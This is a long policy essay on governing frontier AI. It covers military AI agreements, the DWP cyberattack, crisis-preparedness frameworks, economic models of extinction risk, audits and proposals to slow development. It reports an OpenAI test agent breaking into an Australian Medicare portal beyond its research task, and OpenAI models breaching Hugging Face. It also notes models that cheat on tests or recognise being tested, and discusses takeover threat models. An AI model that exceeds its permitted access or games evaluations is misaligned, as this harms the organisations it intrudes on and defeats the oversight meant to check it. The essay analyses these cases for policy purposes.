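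Bessent also describes the rule in the military agreement in two different ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid this, while the second would allow it.

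TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with good will on both sides. A commander who takes only seconds to approve every target a machine suggests is still "involved", and an outside observer could hardly tell him from one who thinks about each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

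An unwritten understanding also depends on the people who reached it. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The fate of the Geneva talks is a reason to want more than an unwritten understanding.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring in many more countries. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the four guardrails he described to MPs, at the summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI will offer draft technical standards for discussion before this year's G20 summit in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Starting with standards is sensible, because "people can step in" means little until someone specifies how to test it.

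The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and the African Union, and its members produce 85% of the world's output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Leaders can proceed without a member. In 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the others adopted a declaration anyway. But a compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over the companies concerned.

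Asked whether Britain could bring the United States and China together on supervising AI, Burnham told *The Economist* that it "feels challenging" but that countries had to aim for global agreement, as UPI's *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester* (2026) reports. He also said that British sanctions rule out Vladimir Putin's attendance at the Manchester G20, although Russia is a member. In October organisers cancelled the group photograph at a G20 event in Atlanta because European diplomats would not pose with Russia's foreign minister.

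Cooperation on using AI has been easier. In September Burnham planned to announce that the British and American defence ministries would develop military AI together, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

The timetable may be a bigger problem than the diplomacy. If AI's hacking ability keeps growing at AISI's latest estimated rate, by the time leaders meet in Manchester it will be able to handle hacking tasks nearly six times as long as those it can handle now.

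### What would a breach cost?

| Effort | Written down? | Can anyone check? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Hardly, because they set few specific duties | None |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | Yes, with a deadline | Partly; anyone can see whether a framework exists | Bad publicity, and fines where later laws apply |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Yes | Each side can see whether the other takes part | None stated |
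| US-China understanding on military AI | No | No | None stated |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet | Possibly, if countries adopt AISI's standards | None proposed so far |

Some countries have agreed on binding rules. The EU's 27 members share one AI Act, with inspections and fines, though they already had common institutions to enforce it. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries don't have to apply it to national security.

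The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, passes all three tests. Countries report how much of each chemical they produce, and members may not trade the chemicals with non-members. Its negotiators had an easier task than they would with AI, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were being developed, while nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that keeps the benefits and removes the danger.

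Access to advanced chips could encourage countries to join an AI agreement, as access to trade did for the ozone agreement. A country that let inspectors into its largest data centres might, for example, gain the right to buy them. Washington already has written, enforceable rules on chips, but it imposed them without China's agreement. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened them to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. A deal that gave China more chips would require Bessent to give up some of the American lead, which he treats as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

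The offer of American chips in return for accepting inspectors may also become less attractive to China as its own chips improve. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

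## How well prepared are public services and officials?

An international agreement on AI may be years away, and until then each country relies mainly on its own public bodies. Hackers use AI to attack those bodies, officials use it in their work, and citizens expect the state to protect them from it. Two break-ins in 2026, one in Britain and one in Australia, tested how well departments can defend themselves.

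### The attack on Britain's benefits department

On the evening of Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected a cyberattack and took several online services down as a precaution. People could not use the portals for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes) or personal independence payment (a disability benefit). By Saturday the department had confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026).

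Regular payments continued during the cyber attack. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes about 2.5 million of them a day, worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The attack mainly hurt people whose circumstances were changing, because they could not open a claim or report new earnings online. Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August, came back on 2 December, though new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. The state pension and child maintenance services followed on 4 December. In DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, officials offered to backdate claims where appropriate and promised not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. They also kept phone lines open for urgent cases, because backdating doesn't help people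 who need money immediately.

Burnham told MPs that staff had followed a "well-rehearsed plan", and DWP put 600 extra people on its helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the department's speed but said precautionary shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment". An organisation that can't tell how far an intruder has got has to switch off everything the intruder might have reached, so a department with better internal barriers might have closed one service instead of several.

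AI's role in the attack remains unproven. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham went from inferring the use of AI to "confirming" it within a single answer to MPs. Downing Street's statement that day used only the weaker word "suggested". By 4 December DWP was citing its investigation with the national cyber agencies, which is a better basis for the claim than inferring it from the attack's speed. But officials have not published the evidence, named the tool or explained whether an agent carried out the attack or people used AI to help them. They have not identified the attackers either, and a minister, Jacqui Smith, would not rule out a hostile state, according to LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*.

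The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has found no evidence that it lost customers' data, although some of the affected systems held such data. The attackers did gain access to some internal technical credentials, according to Libnanews' *Cyberattaque au Royaume-Uni* ("Cyberattack in the United Kingdom"). Early reassurances of this kind deserve caution. After criminals attacked Britain's Legal Aid Agency in 2025, the government said that the stolen records went back to 2007. In October 2026, Sackman told Parliament that a small proportion were older, the earliest from 1978 (*Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident*, 2026). On 3 December a minister told an MP that DWP had not estimated its own costs (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

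### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, without the safeguards that its public models have. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then got the Services Australia server to carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal files, listed others and wrote a small test file.

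The site holds aggregate statistics, so nobody's treatment or payments depended on it, and OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The delay in telling anyone caused more anger. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave to parliament.

| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
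|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator have all heard | 92 |

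OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". During that time OpenAI knew of a way into a government server but the government did not, so a criminal who found the same weakness could have used it too. The EU's Code of Practice would allow five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

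Services Australia was responsible for less of the delay, but its systems had not noticed the intrusion at all, which is a separate concern. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would ask why they missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency learned of the intrusion through an email from the company that built the agent, a warning it could not expect from a malicious attacker. DWP, by contrast, detected its intruder itself and had a plan ready.

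The agent may also have affected three other public bodies, including the Victorian Department of Health, but TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that this was still unconfirmed after the government announced the breach. A taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Nobody can prosecute the agent, so a case would probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew or should have prevented.

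### What governments do with AI

Officials also use AI, with mixed results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed 200 government uses of AI in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than half were meant to automate or tailor services, just under half to improve decisions or forecasts, and nearly a third to strengthen accountability or detect anomalies such as fraud. Many were pilots, and the OECD found that governments struggled to expand them and measure their results, so the review is better evidence of officials' aims than of actual benefits.

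The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimated in 2024 that saving one minute on each complex central government transaction that AI could help with would free about 1,200 years of staff time annually. That is useful, but it is only about a quarter of 1% of the work of half a million civil servants. Larger gains would need reorganisation, which new software doesn't bring by itself.

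From 2015 Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, even while on benefits. They could then receive a demand for money they didn't owe. The government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but a more sophisticated system could repeat the failure if officials trusted its output and left claimants to prove it wrong.

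DWP has been quicker to abandon tools that disappoint. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that it dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one that summarised evidence for decisions on disability benefits. The government replied that such projects are short by design and that it never expected all of them to last, which is fair. Another tool, which stayed in use, scans claimants' letters, which can contain medical and financial details, to pick out vulnerable people for faster help. An internal assessment said that the writers "do not need to know" about it. This is a harder problem, because a claimant whom the software overlooks has no way of discovering the mistake and so can't complain about it.

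### The strike on a school in Minab

The worst consequences of relying on software may come in war. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

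Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

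Palantir's reply could be true even if reliance on AI contributed to the deaths. If a database listed a building's former use as current, the software could work as designed and still pass on the error. Amodei's reply shows how little a supplier may know about how its product is used in a war. The Pentagon, which is investigating itself, is the only body with the records that could settle the matter.

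A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but about 21 people working at any one time could check them all if each check against recent images took half an hour. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war, which would have left more time for checks. An army of that size can supply the staff. The harder requirements are recent information and commanders who stop when somebody raises a doubt.

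### Skilled staff and early access to models

The state also has to protect people from AI that it doesn't use or control, and it needs experts to do so. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in January 2025 that one in three cybersecurity posts in government departments was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. A year later the government admitted that it could not meet its target of securing all its organisations against known weaknesses by 2030. Ten days before the DWP attack, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the government's resilience plans outdated and asked for a cabinet minister to take charge of them. AISI is much better staffed with specialists, but it tests AI models and does not run benefit systems.

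Specialists also need access to the models they are meant to test. In September, Anthropic was reported to have withheld its latest model from AISI, and the government replied that the two still worked closely together. These could both be true, since they may have been working on other models. If officials get a model only when customers do, attackers can start using it the same day testers start looking for its dangers.

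A company may have legitimate reasons to refuse officials access to an unreleased model. The model would be very valuable to thieves, and every extra copy must be protected. Testers can reduce the risk of theft by working on the company's own computers, but then they depend on the company for what they see. A legal right to access would not remove this trade-off, but it would give officials a say in how to resolve it.

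Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and the EU all assume that whoever receives a report can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency's cybersecurity team began to validate it only after the weekend. A company could therefore meet a 72-hour reporting deadline without anyone being ready to act on its report.

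### What a risk register leaves out

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking them. Britain's National Risk Register scores each danger by its likelihood and impact. The assessment behind it excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. The register also treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that makes other dangers worse, rather than a possible emergency in itself.

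AI catastrophes would pass the likelihood test by most estimates. Even the sceptical superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the register's minimum. The two-year limit excludes more, because few forecasters expect the worst outcomes that soon and many defences would take longer to build.

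A government can also rank a danger correctly and still be unprepared for it. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they could with COVID-19.

Financial supervisors can test whether banks would survive a crisis without knowing how likely it is. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve asked the 19 largest American bank groups to show that they could survive a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. Ten could not, and had to find about $75 billion in extra capital. A similar test for AI might assume that most banks rely on the same model and that it fails, or gives them all the same bad advice, on the same day. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that Britain's financial regulators run AI stress tests.

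### Planning for abilities instead of events

Mengesha and colleagues would apply this approach to the whole of government. They start with a library of four kinds of imagined crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether a machine acts without human approval, and look for a scenario to fit every combination. This forces planners to consider unusual cases. It also avoids the mistake of focusing too heavily on one threat, as American planners did when 12 of their 15 national scenarios were about terrorism.

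The next step is a list of 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. Raters compare each ability with each scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the crisis call for this ability?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it?

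Each ability is scored from 1 to 3 in each scenario for its effectiveness and for its harmful side effects. A cautious government could count the scenarios where an ability scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. A government that wanted only decisive tools could require a 3 for effectiveness. Neither approach requires agreement on how likely each crisis is.

In a trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each no more than twice, and they treat the results as illustrations. Twelve of the 13 would usually need advance preparation. Under most of the rules for choosing priorities, the most useful abilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. They suggest that a government could therefore start preparing before settling how much risk it will accept. The agreement between rules is weaker support for this than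 it appears, because most of them share the same minimum score for effectiveness and so tend to give similar results. Under the rule that required decisive tools, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with some of the abilities "may effectively hold nothing". This is probably too strong, since cutting off half the computers a runaway system uses could still give responders more time. But the need for so many abilities at once is a good reason to rehearse the whole response and not only its parts.

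One inexpensive proposal is to name in advance the institution that would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and to check that it has working contacts at AI companies. Britain already has a suitable process in its National Capabilities Assessment, which examined 23 areas of emergency response in 2026. But no department is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

### Rules that change with the evidence

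*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) focuses more on everyday decisions in ministries, courts and regulators. It sets out a six-part method. If a benefits office wanted software to sort letters by urgency, for example, one team would track what current AI systems can do, so that the office notices new capabilities. Officials would then classify the use by the kind of risk, the sensitivity of the service and how easily they could reverse an error. The office can make up for a late payment, but it may not be able to undo the harm of missing a letter from someone in danger.

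Next, the office decides in advance which problems will trigger a response. It might decide that if monthly checks find the software missing more than 1% of urgent letters, staff will go back to reading every letter until someone fixes the software. It also combines several safeguards, such as access limits, logs and human review, because any one of them can fail. Its staff plan covers training, responsibility and how claimants can challenge a result. The office reviews all of this every three or six months, along with any near-misses and changes to the model.

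The triggers are the most useful part of Xavier's framework. Managers who have already spent money on a system will be tempted to explain away its first failures, and a rule written beforehand makes that harder. But a trigger works only if someone measures what sets it off. A rule at Services Australia to shut the portal after an intrusion would have done nothing in June, because nobody there noticed one. Xavier acknowledges he has not tested the framework, and he does not say where an office should set its thresholds.

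### When slow adoption is a danger

Careful procedures slow adoption, and the OECD counts failure to adopt AI among the risks governments face. Officials who have never worked with the technology will find it hard to question a supplier's claims or notice when a system is wrong. A tax office that checks invoices by hand may fall far behind criminals who can use AI to produce thousands of convincing fakes.

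There is also an argument for keeping older methods. DWP could help people during the attack because it still had helplines, jobcentres and staff to run them. If it had closed the helplines and jobcentres to save money once most claimants were online, people with urgent problems would have had nowhere to go. A department that adopts AI quickly and keeps no alternative becomes easier to paralyse.

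Rapid adoption of AI is safest where staff can check the results before anyone relies on them. If a department uses AI to search its own software for weaknesses, engineers can test each reported flaw, and a false alarm only wastes some of their time. If it uses AI to decide benefit claims, a mistake may go unnoticed until a claimant can't pay the rent.

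## How much should a government do before the evidence is complete?

A benefits office can test new software before relying on it, but nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its dangers arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

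Early rules can become outdated, as the computing thresholds in American state laws may. They also gain defenders, such as companies that have already paid to comply and auditors who earn a living from them. But waiting is riskier than it seems, because a law takes time to work. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July 2026, and its audits start in January 2028. If AI's hacking ability keeps growing at AISI's latest estimated rate, models will by then manage hacking tasks about 14 times as long as when the law passed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

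### How large a gamble is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats advanced AI as a gamble that makes people richer every year but might kill everyone. His simplest model needs five quantities:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption that AI brings. He sets it at 10%, about five times the usual American rate.
- δ is the chance each year that AI ends humanity. He tries 1% and 2%.
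- c is consumption per person, with today's level as 1.
- v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so v is now about 6.
- γ is risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer.

One more year of AI gains people g and costs them δ × v(c), so they should carry on until v(c) = g/δ. With a yearly risk of 1%, that happens when v reaches 10. Richer people have more to lose by dying, so v rises with consumption, and γ determines how fast:

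v(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), if γ is more than 1

Here ū is a constant set so that v equals 6 today. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 when ln c has risen by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10% annual growth, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. People should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

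In a second version of the model, the risk comes only once, at the start, and AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%. The last two columns of the table give the largest risk worth taking under these assumptions.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction along the way | Largest one-off risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
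|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones doesn't think a γ of 1 is believable, because it implies that a person would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite consumption. Economists usually assume a higher value. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a one-off risk of only about 7%, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more.

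The answer is also very sensitive to δ. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should stop at once whatever their γ, because the expected loss from another year is 12% of consumption (2% × 6) and the gain is only 10%. Jones says that he made up both values of δ. Nobody can measure the real risk to within a factor of two, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to proceed.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do, because they are measured in the same units as the risk. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases therefore has a much better reason to hurry than someone who expects it to make people richer. People in poor countries also have more to gain from growth and may reasonably accept a bigger gamble. This could help explain why African governments write more about development than about safety.

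Jones's first model leaves out some of a government's options. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension by another writer, lets people pause AI to work on safety and lets the economy grow without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

A second paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which is a way of pricing small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 0.01% chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

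If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the average American's share of a year's output (about $85,000). Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year. If the risk is 0.01%, removing it is worth $1,000 a person, or $100 a year. The figure is also $1,000 if the risk is 1% but the spending removes only a hundredth of it. A government setting a budget therefore needs to know how well its measures work just as much as how large the danger is.

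Jones builds this into a formula. Let δ₀ be the risk if nobody does anything (1% in his main case) and φ the share of it that money could ever remove (half). T is the number of years before the danger arrives (10), and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's national output would eliminate (half). L is the value of the rest of a person's life, about 120 years of income after allowing for the ten-year wait. The best share of output to spend each year is then roughly

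s ≈ φ × δ₀ × L − 1/(ξ × T)

With the main values this gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of output. The shortcut works only for small shares, because it ignores that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Jones's exact answer is 15.8% of output every year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the shortcut gives 10% and the exact answer is 8.3%. If the risk is 0.1%, the first term falls to 0.06, the result is negative, and the best choice is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the risk is 0.01%, or if it stays at 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective.

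Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. The average is a poor guide to a budget, because a government has to choose one amount without knowing which case applies. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

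The zero also depends on Jones's assumption that safety spending is very inefficient from the first dollar, so that a year's output, about $29 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. But a government can fund its best options first. Removing a 0.01% risk would be worth about $340 billion to 340 million Americans. A testing body with AISI's budget of around $80 million a year would cost $800 million over a decade, so it would pay for itself if it removed 1/425 of that risk. To do so, it would have to be more than a hundred times as effective per dollar as Jones assumes. That is plausible for the first few hundred specialists a government hires, but much less so for the hundred-thousandth.

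Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies much more spending to guard against catastrophes, even without counting people who are not yet born. They think democratic governments can't justify this spending by appealing to future generations, because the same argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

### What other industries tolerate

Regulators of dangerous industries often start from a level of risk they will not accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards the risk of an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year.

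A 10% chance over five years is about one in 48 a year, roughly 100 times the British limit. The experts in the Delphi study put the five-year chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 AI risks, though some of them may have been thinking of financial losses rather than deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold.

The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, about one in 20,000 a year, would pass the British test if only frequency counted. It would fail by a wide margin if the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, because even an accident that killed a million people would then be tolerable only once in 100 million years.

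These limits would be hard to apply to AI. Engineers estimate how often a chemical plant will fail from records of thousands of valves and pumps, and no such records exist for misaligned AI. A regulator who applied the British limit would ban or allow models based on a number that nobody can check. The nuclear industry's burden of proof is easier to copy. A reactor's operator has to show that it is safe before switching it on, whereas AI companies may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. If AI companies had to follow the nuclear rule, METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report would be a serious obstacle rather than just an embarrassment.

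### Transparency and audits

Requiring companies to publish what they know about AI's dangers gives outsiders a chance to see a large one coming. If the danger proves small, the requirement will have cost little, since a large developer needs some lawyers and some of its researchers' time to comply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies' risk reports often reveal things that are alarming, enlightening or embarrassing to the companies.

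He also explains why this may not last. A company can satisfy the law with a report that tells readers very little, and he thinks it would be hard to write reporting requirements that Meta or xAI couldn't game. Anthropic already has a California compliance document separate from its own safety policy. Disclosure also can't prevent harm unless someone with the power to act reads it.

Compulsory tests and audits supply some of that power. Amodei now proposes a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI", 2026). Regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. The powers to block training and internal use matter most for self-improving AI, which current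 American and British checks can miss.

If the danger proves small, requiring approval before release will have delayed every new model and kept out any good ones that an overcautious regulator blocked. David Sacks says that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for being slow. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of aviation, but aircraft designs change over decades, while an AI model would usually be obsolete by the time an agency had spent a year reviewing it.

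Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this. Such an evaluator might have heard about the warning signs at OpenAI weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

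### Commitments triggered by test results

A government can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding now what evidence would make it act later. Baum (2024) recommended something like this in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, which listed seven characteristics an AI might need to take over the world, including hacking, long-term strategy and the ability to increase its own intelligence. The models of 2024 fell well short, so he thought aggressive measures might be unwarranted until warning signs appeared. AI has since become far better at hacking and now speeds up AI research, so by his rule the case for stronger measures is better than it was.

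The largest companies already make "if-then" commitments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous ability and promise to withhold a model that reaches one until the right safeguards are ready. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes extending this to the whole industry. A developer whose model failed a test would pause certain work and tell its rivals, who would pause related work until everyone had suitable precautions. This would remove much of the commercial penalty for reporting a failed test.

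If the danger never appears, a well-placed trigger never fires and imposes almost no burden. But triggers are hard to place. According to Mengesha, false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Triggers also depend on reliable tests, and models sometimes cheat or recognise that they are being tested. If AISI's directors are right that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only once it is under way, some triggers will fire too late.

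Companies can also loosen their own promises. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. A law could remove that option. It should probably set an exact threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, because in experiments Mengesha cites, players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing to the common defence, even when they wanted to cooperate.

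### Resilience

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Spending on it is the easiest to defend if the danger from AI proves small, because better backups in hospitals and spare staff on government helplines also help against ordinary criminals, floods and software faults. It is also valuable if the danger proves large, because prevention sometimes fails. If safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and attackers make 50 attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%.

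Mengesha explains why firms prepare too little for crises. Everyone benefits when a power company can survive an attack, but the company pays, so each firm has reason to leave the spending to others. Emergency systems that go unused for years also tend to decay. Mengesha proposes a public register of imagined crises, for which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and how much money they had set aside. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to follow their plans.

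Companies may resist because a precise plan limits their freedom in a crisis. A more basic objection is that resilience helps least in the worst cases. Backups can help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but not if an AI has permanently taken control of the computers the backups run on. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk.

### Slowing frontier development

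Of all these measures, slowing down sacrifices the most benefit if the danger proves small, but it could prevent the most harm if the danger proves large. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face breach. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's were, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He believes today's models are good enough to study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

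His proposals would gain less time than that unless governments made them law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, suggests a speed limit on self-improvement. Diario TI reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The latter is close to what Amodei wants, though the real delay would be shorter because developers could keep using their older models.

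Jones's optimistic scenario, in which AI cuts each person's chance of dying from 1% to 0.5% a year, gives a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Waiting a year exposes everyone to an extra 0.5% chance of death, so, counting only deaths, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If the chance of extinction is 10%, as AI experts estimate for a world of rapid progress, a year's delay has to remove just over a twentieth of the risk. The delay can't be worthwhile under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, because the total risk is less than half a point. If slow drug trials would hold up the cures anyway, delaying AI would cause far fewer deaths.

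Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks this objection is weaker than Amodei believes because the American lead is large. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group would prefer an international effort. Others want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Sanders, answered Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

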